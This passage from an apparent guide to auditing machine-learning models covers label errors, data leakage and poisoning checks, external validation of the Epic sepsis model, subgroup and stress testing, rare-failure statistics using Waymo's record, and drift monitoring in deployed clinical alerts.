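Later studies found higher error rates. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used a complete human relabelling of the same ImageNet photographs, according to which 11.1% of the labels are wrong. An earlier relabelling puts the figure at 15.7%, and the two relabellings agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of images. Error rates can be higher in medical data. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), AI agents recomputed the answers to 1,047 test questions on medical calculations, and at least 27.3% of the original answers were probably wrong. The true share may be higher, because the agents did not agree on another 160 questions.

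Several of these studies also show that the algorithms miss many wrong labels. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* reports that on medical images confident learning tends to be right about the labels it flags but misses many other errors. Larson and Leach found that their models had learned the wrong labels as if they were correct and predicted them with confidence. The tobacco collection contains placeholder pages that read "image not available", most of them labelled as advertisements. All 45 classifiers trained on the original labels labelled every such page in the test set as an advertisement, so none of them could have exposed the error.

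In driving images, the most common label error is an object that nobody labelled. A detector trained on such images learns to treat real pedestrians as background, and a test that uses them counts correct detections as false alarms. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel four image sets for *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, with at least 11 annotators judging each object. In Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the original labels missed 11.1% of visible objects. In KITTI, another driving set, the figure was 41.5%, but this includes areas that KITTI's makers had deliberately marked as "don't care". Counting only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the annotators largely agreed, the missing objects equal 2.4% of KITTI's original labels. An auditor has to decide which objects matter for braking before quoting any of these figures.

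Penquitt and colleagues then tested algorithms on the errors they had found. The best method on all four datasets was also one of the simplest. It lists the objects that a detector finds but nobody labelled, so that reviewers can check those with the highest confidence first. On Cityscapes it found 44% of the errors, and 28% of its suggestions were right. Three specialised methods did worse, although two of them had done well on artificial errors. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) describes a newer approach that trains a network on deliberately planted errors. It helped find 459 real errors in Cityscapes, far fewer than the thousands that Penquitt and colleagues later counted, but the two studies may not have covered the same images or used the same rules.

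Auditors should therefore use an algorithm to find errors and a random sample to estimate how many there are. They can also use the sample to test the algorithm. If the algorithm flagged only 5 of the 12 wrong labels in the alert's sample, it probably misses many errors in the rest of the data.

Test sets of hard cases need an extra check for wrong labels. All 66 of Guo's standard classifiers got the same 1,892 ImageNet photographs wrong. Among those whose correct label could be settled, 61% were mislabelled in ImageNet. A supplier who builds a "difficult" test set from the alert's past failures could likewise be collecting mistakes in the records. Careful selection by people can prevent this. ImageNet-A contains photographs that fooled an earlier model and that people then screened for clarity. Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole.

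### Duplicates and leakage

When a model is tested on records it was trained on, its score reflects memorisation as well as its ability to handle new records. Guidance from the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, describes the data for independent checks as separate but "possibly overlapping". In an audit, however, any overlap with the training data is a defect, and the auditors should measure and remove it.

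Near-copies are harder to find than exact copies. In the tobacco collection, two scans of one page differ in dirt and angle, and two orders on the same form differ in the typed text. Larson and Leach first used a method that needs little computation, turning each page into a list of numbers and picking the ten most similar training pages for every test page. They then compared the text and the matching visual details of each pair. At least 35.2% of the test documents had a near-duplicate in the training set, and for product specifications the share was 82.2%. Only removing the duplicates would fix this. Dividing the collection again would not help, since a separate validation set had almost the same overlap.

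In hospital data, the duplicates come mainly from patients who return. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked with 422,534 admissions from 180,640 patients. They split the data by date and removed from the test set anyone who also appeared in the training set. Auditors of the example alert can check for this overlap by comparing the coded patient numbers in the two sets.

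Ramadan and colleagues looked for a subtler fault called label leakage, in which an input contains information that nobody has at the time of the prediction. They trained models to predict deaths in hospital from diagnosis codes alone. The best scored 0.976 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the hospital finalises these billing codes only after discharge, and the most predictive ones included "brain death" and "encounter for palliative care", so the model was largely relying on records of the outcome itself. Of 92 published models that predicted events within the same admission, 37 used diagnosis codes, although the databases' documentation warned against it. All 92 used two versions of one public database, so the share among models trained on suppliers' private data is unknown.

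To look for leakage, auditors fix the moment of prediction and check when the hospital's system stored each input. Other timestamps can mislead. For instance, a "present on admission" flag describes the patient's condition at admission, but coders add it after they have assigned the codes. For the example alert, an order for antibiotics would be a suspicious input because it may mean that a doctor has already recognised the sepsis.

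An input can also be part of the label's definition. *Label leakage unmasked* describes autism screening models that receive the same questionnaire answers that a scoring rule had used to produce the label. These models only reproduce the rule. The same would happen if the hospital defined sepsis by a lactate threshold and used the same lactate result as an input to the alert.

Some clues are available at prediction time but useless elsewhere. About 92% of the tobacco documents carry an identification number stamped on them by lawyers. A classifier using only features of these numbers reached 69% accuracy on 16 categories, and a leading model lost 11 points when Larson and Leach erased the numbers. Auditors can test the alert similarly by removing or shuffling inputs that should have no medical meaning, such as the record number or device code.

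### Age and tampering

Accurate data can still be out of date. Every document in the tobacco collection dates from 2006 or earlier, so a high score on it cannot show that a model will recognise an electronic invoice from 2024. Ramadan and colleagues used admissions from 2008 to 2019, but US hospitals switched to a new system of diagnosis codes in October 2015, so the researchers had to translate the later codes into the earlier ones. The auditors of the example alert would plot the number of records and the share labelled septic for each month. A sudden jump may come from a new definition of sepsis or a new blood analyser rather than from a change in the patients. Monitoring and later audits check whether live data have since diverged from the training data.

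Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with training examples to make a model misbehave. An attacker may change many labels to make the model worse overall, or add a few records that pair a rare marker with a wrong label. The second method can produce a model that passes every ordinary test and fails only when the marker appears. The identification numbers on the tobacco documents were accidental markers of this kind. In one example, a classifier changed its answer when Larson and Leach erased the number.

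Auditors can look for several signs of tampering:

- training records that have no matching patient in the hospital's own system
- labels that differ from the original notes, especially if one account changed many of them
- clusters of almost identical records with the same unlikely label
- files that no longer match their digital signature.

A signature can't reveal poisoning that happened before someone signed the files. Random sampling is also unlikely to catch a small attack. If 20 of 100,000 records were poisoned, a sample of 400 would have about an 8% chance of including any of them. Controlling who can add or change records therefore matters more than inspecting the records afterwards.

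### What a data audit cannot show

A model trained on good data can still perform poorly. Training involves chance, and Paterson and colleagues note that repeated training produces different models, from which developers must choose. Two versions of the example alert could learn from the same flawless records and miss different patients. Performance also depends on the loss function and threshold the developers choose, which an audit of the data does not examine.

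Data defects alone are also not enough to judge how bad a model is. When Larson and Leach corrected all the defects together and retrained 13 models, the scores rose by only 0.9 to 2.9 points. Penquitt and colleagues found that better labels changed detectors' scores but left their ranking largely the same. The stable ranking may reassure a buyer choosing between suppliers, but it is less reassuring for safety, where a requirement such as 80% sensitivity is absolute.

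Many models also start from another model's parameters. In the AMLAS example, the developers may begin with a network from a self-driving truck, so even a perfect audit of the road-sign images would miss the data used to train the truck's network. Large general-purpose models learn from text and images gathered across the web. At the pace of the seven students, checking a billion documents would take about 5,000 years. Auditors can still estimate the collection's error rate from a sample, because the sample size they need hardly depends on the size of the collection. But they can't trace the origin of every record or find a few poisoned ones.

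If the supplier keeps its training data secret, auditors cannot sample it or tell whether their test patients were in it. The best substitute is to test the model on patients admitted after its training ended, and to record the origin, coverage and label quality of the training data as unverified.

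## Testing whether the model suits its task

Even with flawless training data, the example alert could be unsuitable because its developers trained it to predict the wrong thing or because it makes too many errors on this hospital's patients. Auditors should first check what it predicts, since accurate predictions of the wrong thing would not be useful.

### Whether the model predicts the right thing

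Developers cannot train a model directly on patients' need for help, so they have to choose a label already in the records to stand in for it. The best-known case of a bad choice is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. It was meant to find people with complex health needs, but its label was the cost of their care.

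In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the algorithm's inputs and scores and the medical records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at one large academic hospital. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th. The researchers compared the scores with the patients' later healthcare costs and with how ill they were.

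The algorithm predicted cost well. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. But it failed as a measure of need. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, probably because they had more difficulty getting care and less trust in the health system. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated Black patients' needs, even though race was not among the inputs.

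To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real algorithm would probably not close the gap between these shares fully, because the simulation used the patients' actual illnesses rather than predictions. The researchers also trained new models on the same hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of scores in a model that predicted cost and 26.7% in one that predicted chronic conditions.

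The doctors who made the final decisions corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

Auditors can run the same check on any model by comparing its scores with an outcome that is closer to the model's purpose than the training label is. The example alert is meant to get patients treated earlier. If its developers dated each case of sepsis from the first order for antibiotics, they trained it to predict when doctors recognise sepsis, and it may do worst on patients whose sepsis is recognised late. The auditors would therefore also test it against signs of organ failure in laboratory results.

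### Testing the model on other hospitals' patients

External validation means testing a model on patients from a place whose data its developers did not use. The Epic Sepsis Model shows why hospitals need external validation. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the model, made by the medical record software company Epic Systems, when Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of it in 2021. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, with sepsis in 2,552 of the stays.

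Their main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random septic patient gets a higher score than a random patient without sepsis. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model missed 1,709 septic cases, so its sensitivity was 33%. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of these alerts were correct. It flagged only 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics.

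In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021), an account by the university's health policy institute, Singh attributes the difference to how sepsis cases were labelled. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong, given its definition. A buyer reading a supplier's figure therefore has to ask how the supplier defined sepsis and dated each case.

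Results for this first version also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. According to *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, also from the Michigan institute, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

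Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, each of which had tuned it first. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model flagged 60% of septic patients.

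| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of alerts that were true | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and its AUCs roughly matched the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But if Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have flagged fewer than 60% of its septic patients.

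The last row of the table matters just as much. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who became septic before then. Counting these patients as missed lowers the sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42% (0.60 × 0.70). Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of how well the scores work, but an auditor checking a requirement to flag 80% of septic patients has to include them.

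Alerts can also distort the test. Staff who see an alert may order more cultures and antibiotics. Because these orders are part of the usual research definition of sepsis, an alert can make a patient more likely to be counted as a sepsis case, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues acknowledged this risk, though sepsis rates at their sites did not change after the new version was introduced. A silent test avoids the problem because the software stores the scores without showing them to anyone. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a silent test of the same Epic version on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts.

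The number of septic cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on which of three official or widely used definitions of sepsis was applied to the same patients and scores. A requirement of 80% sensitivity is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which definition of sepsis to use.

The mix of patients made an even larger difference. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC was 0.89 overall, but 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. This figure is more relevant for an alert that watches admitted patients, like the example alert.

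### Measuring the example alert

Suppose the auditors draw 200 of last year's septic patients at random, after clinicians have confirmed the diagnoses, and run the stored model on their readings. They count a patient as flagged only if the alarm would have come before treatment began. The alert flags 150 of the 200, which gives a sensitivity of 75%. With p as the share flagged and n as the number of patients, a simple 95% confidence interval is:

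p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/200) = 0.75 ± 0.06

The interval runs from about 69% to 81%. The Wilson formula gives nearly the same result, 68.6% to 80.5%. Both intervals include the required 80%, so the test does not show whether the alert meets the requirement.

If the auditors tested the alert on all 1,000 septic patients and it flagged 750, the interval would narrow to 72–78% and the alert would clearly have failed. With only 200 patients, the alert would have to flag about 170, or 85%, for the whole interval to lie above 80%.

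The criteria should state beforehand what happens when a result is inconclusive. Since the burden of proof lies with the supplier, the requirement should count as unmet until a larger test shows that the model meets it. A hospital that waits for proof of failure could keep using a weak alert for years because it tested the alert on too few patients to reveal the weakness.

Sensitivity alone does not show whether staff can work with the alert. Suppose it did reach 80%, with a false positive rate of 15%. In a year it would flag 800 septic patients and 0.15 × 19,000 = 2,850 others. The share of alerts that are true, called the positive predictive value, would be:

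800 / (800 + 2,850) ≈ 22%

That is ten alerts a day, of which about two are true. Staff who get used to false alarms may start to dismiss true ones, so the auditors should also ask how much time each alert takes and how nurses respond.

The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on how common sepsis is. At one threshold in the Massachusetts test, where 2.9% of patients had sepsis, the model had a sensitivity of 82.4% and a false positive rate of 19.3%, and 11.4% of its alerts were correct. In the example hospital, where 5% of patients have sepsis, a model with the same two rates would be correct in 18% of its alerts. A supplier can therefore quote an accurate figure from a hospital with many septic patients that would be too high for a hospital with fewer.

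### The medical algorithmic audit, step by step

An average cannot show which patients an alert fails. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for identifying these patients, adapted from a method for internal audits of AI products. Its worked example is a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays.

In the first step, scoping, the auditors write down the model's intended use (what it detects, in whom and for which staff) and its intended impact, such as a shorter wait for surgery. They also name any outcome so severe that it should never happen. They need this record to notice, for example, that a ward is using the example alert on children when its developers intended it for adults.

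In the mapping stage, they follow a patient's path through the hospital and list what could go wrong before, in and after the model. Engineers call this failure modes and effects analysis. Each failure gets a score for severity and one for how often it is likely to occur, and a third for how easily staff would detect it if that differs between failures. The hip fracture audit used scales of 1 to 4. An occurrence score of 4 meant several times a day, and 1 meant at most once in six months. For the example alert, with the two scores multiplied as engineers usually do, part of the list might look like this:

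| Possible failure | Severity | Occurrence | Risk number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score falls because the lactate result is old | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| The alarm goes to a doctor who is off duty | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| A false alarm follows routine surgery | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The number only ranks risks for further work. An alarm that nobody receives could kill a patient, while a false alarm after surgery mostly wastes time, yet both score 8. Liu and colleagues warn against setting a pass mark and note that such analyses can be incomplete and hard to reproduce.

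Next the auditors collect the documents, the test data and, if possible, the model. Liu and colleagues consider full access to the training data a low priority and a datasheet more practical, because errors on those data often have little to do with errors in use. They also think that black-box access provides most of what white-box access would. This is more accurate for finding where an alert fails than for finding why it fails.

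Testing is the most important stage before anyone acts on the results, and it starts with reading the errors one by one. In the hip fracture audit, many of the misread X-rays showed abnormal bones or joints, for instance from Paget's disease. Nobody had labelled such cases, so the auditor labelled all of them, including those the model had read correctly. The error rate was 50% in this group, compared with 2.5% overall.

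The extra labelling was necessary because a count of errors does not give an error rate. Suppose 20 of the 50 patients missed by the example alert were on surgical wards. To interpret that figure, the auditors need to know how many of the 200 septic patients were on those wards. If there were 40, the alert flagged only half of them, with an interval of 35% to 65%, compared with 130 of the other 160 (81%).

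The auditors also test subgroups chosen in advance. Some are defined by routine patient data, such as age, sex and hospital site. Comparing errors between groups of people raises questions of fairness, which need separate measures. Other subgroups are chosen using knowledge of the task. One model for detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. A chest drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung. The model had partly learned to recognise patients whom doctors had already treated, and it did worse on those who still needed a diagnosis.

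A search through many subgroups will turn up some that look bad by chance. If the alert were equally good everywhere and the auditors ran 20 independent comparisons at the 95% level, they would have a 64% chance of at least one false finding. Liu and colleagues therefore treat subgroup results as leads to confirm in a large enough sample. In the example, the auditors would test the alert on a new set of septic surgical patients before reporting that it fails on surgical wards.

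In stress tests, which Liu and colleagues call adversarial tests, the auditors deliberately change the inputs. Researchers who did this to a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays found that the letters marking left and right, and the position of the patient's shoulders, could mislead it. For the example alert, the auditors could delete the lactate result, make it 12 hours older, or enter a temperature in Fahrenheit. A patient's score should not drop sharply because a result is missing, and the software should reject a temperature of 101 °C. All of these tests require only black-box access.

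In the final stage, reflection, the developers and the hospital decide how to act on the results. The developers can retrain the model, change its threshold or narrow its intended use. The hospital cannot change the model, but it can add human checks, stop using the alert for some patients or withdraw it. One option in the worked example was to exclude patients with deformed hips. This works only if staff can identify those patients before the model runs, and it may leave them with worse care than others. Liu and colleagues also suggest agreeing in advance on a minimum performance below which the hospital immediately stops using the model.

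### Rare failures and the rule of three

Some failures are so rare or so serious that the auditors hope to see none at all. A test without failures still leaves room for a failure rate above zero. If each trial fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance is 5%:

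(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, means that after n independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If the example alert flagged all 30 septic patients on one ward, it could still miss up to about 10% of such patients in the long run.

The rule makes very low failure rates almost impossible to prove by testing. To support the usual safety-critical baseline failure rate of 10⁻⁹, auditors would need three billion trials without a failure, and strictly speaking, they would have to start again after every retraining.

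Road accidents show what is feasible. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, publishes its crashes and mileage by city, along with estimated rates for human drivers on similar streets. By the end of June 2026, its cars had no crashes with serious injuries in three of the cities:

| City | Miles without a human driver | Upper limit, 3/n, per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
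| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo had no such crashes in any of the three cities, but the strength of the evidence differs. In Los Angeles, Waymo's highest plausible crash rate is less than a third of the human rate. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two such crashes on average over the same distance, with about a 15% chance of having none, so Waymo's record there does not yet show that its cars are safer in this respect. Austin is borderline because Waymo's highest plausible rate there is just below the human rate, but would be just above it with the two-sided intervals that Waymo uses.

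Measuring the rate of rarer accidents takes more miles of driving. Even if Waymo's cars had never had a certain kind of accident in their 271.3 million miles, that would not quite show that it happens less than once in 100 million miles.

It is easy to overlook whether test trials are independent. Sixty video frames of one stop sign are not 60 independent trials, because whatever hides the sign in one frame probably hides it in the next. Similarly, a million test miles on the same dry streets provide little evidence about how the model performs in snow.

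### Covering the operating domain

The operating domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. A coverage test checks that the system performs well enough in each of these conditions, rather than on average. For the road-sign model in the AMLAS example, the auditors could test each of the 183 pairs of condition levels, such as heavy rain with a half-hidden sign. To show that the model misses fewer than 5% of stop signs under a given pair, they would need to test it on 3/0.05 = 60 different stop signs without a miss.

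One photograph has a level for each of the six conditions, so it covers 15 pairs. A well-planned set of roughly a thousand signs could therefore cover all the pairs. Covering each of the 1,728 full combinations 60 times would take 103,680 signs. The smaller test is feasible but would probably miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as fog, glare and a damaged sign.

For some conditions, a mathematical proof can replace sampling. Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment Under Semantic Specifications*, describe a method called AuditAI, which checks a whole range of conditions at once. Its requirements have the form:

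F(x, y) ≤ 0 for every input x with e(x) in S

Here e(x) is the property that varies, such as the angle of a face to the camera, and S is the range to verify, such as angles below 30°. The model's output is y, and F is a formula that is at or below zero when the output is acceptable. The software calculates the worst output that any input in the range could produce. If that output is acceptable, the range goes onto a specification sheet, and users can check whether a new image falls inside it before they rely on the model.

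Developers have to build the model for this method from the start, because the model shares part of its network with a second model that generates images. Auditors could not apply the method to a finished product from an uncooperative supplier. The proof also covers only variations that somebody has listed and that the image generator can represent. An angle is easy to express as a number, but a closed road is much harder because cones, signs, lorries and workers can stand in countless arrangements.

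### A good average and one bad condition

Waymo's cars have had persistent problems with road closures, although their overall injury record is very good. By the company's own figures to June 2026, they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently found 68% fewer crashes per mile in four cities, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

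On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The department called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard because there are people and equipment in such zones. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, also mentions a video of a Waymo car trying to get past police who were holding back traffic.

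Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective work. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that in June Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software could let them enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving. The incursions continued despite these measures.

The crash statistics could hardly have shown this. Waymo compares its cars with a human benchmark that covers surface streets and excludes freeways. A car that drives into a closure without hitting anything adds no injury crash to the record, even if it comes close to a worker. Closures also make up so few of the 271.3 million miles that even a high failure rate in them would barely change the average.

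An auditor would therefore count how many closures the cars met and how many they entered, instead of counting miles. If a new software version handled about 300 different closures without an error, Waymo could show by the rule of three that it enters fewer than 1% of closures. Some of the closures could be on test tracks and others in simulation, where software can generate the layouts automatically. A few repeats of the May incidents would show only that the cars can now handle those closures.

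Until a fix has passed such a test, the safest response is to shrink the operating domain. California's restriction keeps Waymo's cars off freeways until the company shows that its corrective action works. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets but continued service on surface streets.

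## Detecting when a deployed model stops being fit for use

The example alert could pass every test on last year's patients and still miss more cases next winter, even if its code hasn't changed. The usual cause is drift, a change over time in the inputs or in how they relate to the correct answers. Drift can make a model perform worse. Auditors look for it by comparing current data and error rates with those from a period when the model met its requirements.

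### Three kinds of drift

A model's data consist of inputs x and correct answers y. Their joint distribution can be written in two ways, where p(y | x) is the chance of an answer given the inputs:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, classify drift by which probability distribution changes. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the same readings still point to the same diagnosis. In label shift, the condition becomes more or less common, so p(y) changes, but patients who have it look the same as before. In concept drift, p(y | x) changes, so the same readings now have a different correct answer.

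| Kind of drift | Hospital | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | A new geriatric ward brings in older patients | A driverless taxi service expands from a dry city to a snowy one |
| Label shift | Sepsis becomes more common during a flu season | More cyclists use a road after the city adds a cycle lane |
| Concept drift | Doctors adopt a new definition of sepsis | A new law makes cars stop at a signal where they used to slow down |

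One event can cause several kinds of drift at once. If a new blood analyser gives lactate values 10% higher than the old one, the inputs change, and so does what a given value implies about the patient.

Under pure label shift, the alert's sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same, but the share of alerts that are correct changes, as it does between hospitals. For the example alert, that share would rise from 22% to 37% if 10% of patients had sepsis and fall to 12% if only 2.5% did. Nurses could think the alert had got worse when sepsis had only become rarer.

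### Comparing live data with reference data

A two-sample test estimates whether two sets of data could come from the same distribution. To test the lactate values in the example hospital, the auditors could use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test:

1. They choose reference patients from the period of the last successful audit. Using last month instead would hide slow drift, because the reference would drift too.
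2. They choose current patients from the same season and take one value per patient, since repeated values from one patient are not independent.
3. For every lactate level, they calculate the share of patients at or below it in each sample, and they note the largest gap between the two shares.
4. They compare this gap with 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)), where n and m are the sample sizes. Chance alone exceeds this limit about 5% of the time. With 1,000 patients in each sample, the limit is 0.061.
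5. If 62% of reference patients but only 53% of current patients have a lactate of 1.5 or less, the gap is at least 0.09. The auditors then look for the cause, such as a new analyser or a different mix of patients.

Dolin and colleagues recommend the Anderson–Darling test when rare extreme values matter most. To test many inputs at once, they suggest the maximum mean discrepancy, which takes two samples and compares how similar records are within each sample with how similar they are between samples. Such tests need larger samples as the number of inputs grows.

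A test shows whether chance could explain a difference, but not how large the difference is. The population stability index, which comes from credit scoring, measures the size. The auditors divide an input into bins and calculate the share of patients in each bin, p in the reference data and q in the current data. The index is the sum over bins of (q − p) × ln(q/p). If the split between two bins moves from 50/50 to 60/40, it is:

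0.1 × ln(0.6/0.5) + (−0.1) × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.018 + 0.022 ≈ 0.04

Many analysts treat index values below 0.1 as negligible and values above 0.25 as large, but these limits ignore sample size. With ten bins and 100 patients in each sample, chance alone produces an index of about 0.18 on average. With 1,000 patients in each sample, a shift in a two-category split from 50/50 to 60/40 has an index of only 0.04, yet it is about 4.5 standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate), far more than chance would explain. Auditors therefore need a significance test as well as the index.

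An emergency brake has to act before 1,000 images can be collected, so each image needs its own check. An out-of-distribution monitor checks how closely each input resembles the training data. One common design uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. After training on the same images as the main model, it rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error marks an image as unfamiliar. SMIRK, an experimental emergency brake for pedestrians that Swedish researchers built and tested in a simulator, uses such a monitor to reject unfamiliar images. This prevents some needless braking, but the system may fail to brake for a real pedestrian in an unusual scene. An auditor would count the real pedestrians among the rejected images and check whether the share of rejected images is rising.

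The number of inputs flagged as unusual depends on the threshold, so it may not show drift. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, simulated the monitoring of two commercial chest X-ray products at two NHS trusts. At one trust, they used a set of 898 images to choose a threshold that would flag nearly a tenth of those same images. The 78 images their software flagged as outliers are therefore no evidence of drift. However, 90% of them had real quality problems, such as bad positioning, and the reasons for the flags are useful to the X-ray department.

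### Why input drift is only a warning

Inputs can change a lot without making a model worse. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group before and after COVID-19 appeared (*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, 2024). A test that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the first wave after some delay, but the model's average AUC for 14 conditions remained fairly stable.

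The average may have hidden some changes. When the researchers artificially increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the average scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual conditions were more sensitive. The drift test also missed some changes. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in those aged 65 or over had to reach 30% before the test detected it. The test never detected an increase in the share of men when each sample had 500 images. It detected a 40% increase with 4,000 images, but a small provider might need months to take that many X-rays.

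A model can also get worse while its inputs stay the same. If doctors adopt a broader definition of sepsis, patients' readings do not change, but the alert may miss many of the newly included cases. No test of inputs alone can detect this, so a hospital that measured sensitivity only after an input alarm might never find out. Kore and colleagues recommend using drift alarms to decide when to obtain new labels and fully re-evaluate the model. That is sensible as long as the hospital also measures performance when there is no alarm.

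Once labels are available, Dolin and colleagues suggest marking each prediction as right or wrong and running a two-sample test on the inputs and these marks together. The test can reveal that errors have moved, for instance from medical to surgical wards, even if their total has not changed.

### Late and missing diagnoses

Performance checks compare a model's predictions with the correct answers, which in hospitals often arrive late or not at all. A sepsis diagnosis may take days, and a review of the notes takes longer. The cases confirmed quickly may be the obvious ones, which a sepsis alert finds most easily, so a sensitivity calculated on the last day of the month could be too high. Auditors can avoid this by allowing the same time, such as 30 days, for each month's patients to have their diagnoses confirmed.

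Hospitals sometimes use a substitute label, such as a billing code or a laboratory result, but these labels can drift too. If a hospital changes its billing rules, an alert's measured sensitivity may change even though the alert itself has not.

Correct answers are hardest to get for patients the model did not flag, because clinicians may not look at them again. For software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists read a random selection of the images it calls normal. For the example alert, this method would require many reviews to find a few missed cases. With a false positive rate of 15%, the alert leaves 16,350 patients a year unflagged, 200 of whom have sepsis. A random sample of 500 would contain only about six of them.

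Sampling mainly where missed cases are likely is more efficient. Suppose a tenth of the unflagged patients had signs of organ failure in their blood results, and 160 of the 200 missed cases were among them. A sample of 500 from this group would contain about 49 missed cases. The auditors would still need a sample from the other nine-tenths, and would weight the two results as in the stratified sample of labels.

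### When treatment hides a correct prediction

Even a prompt and accurate diagnosis can mislead if the alert has changed the patient's outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the blood pressure stays stable, the prediction looks like a false alarm.

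Suppose 1,000 patients a year would develop sepsis without the alert. The alert flags 800 of them, and early treatment prevents sepsis in 200 of these. The records then show 800 septic patients, of whom the alert flagged 600. Its measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 75%, and the share of correct alerts falls from 22% to 16%, although the model is as good as before.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated this effect with a published model based on hospital records. The model's measured AUC fell as doctors treated flagged patients more often and as the treatment became more effective, although its true performance stayed the same. A hospital might mistake this drop for a failing model and abandon an alert that was helping patients.

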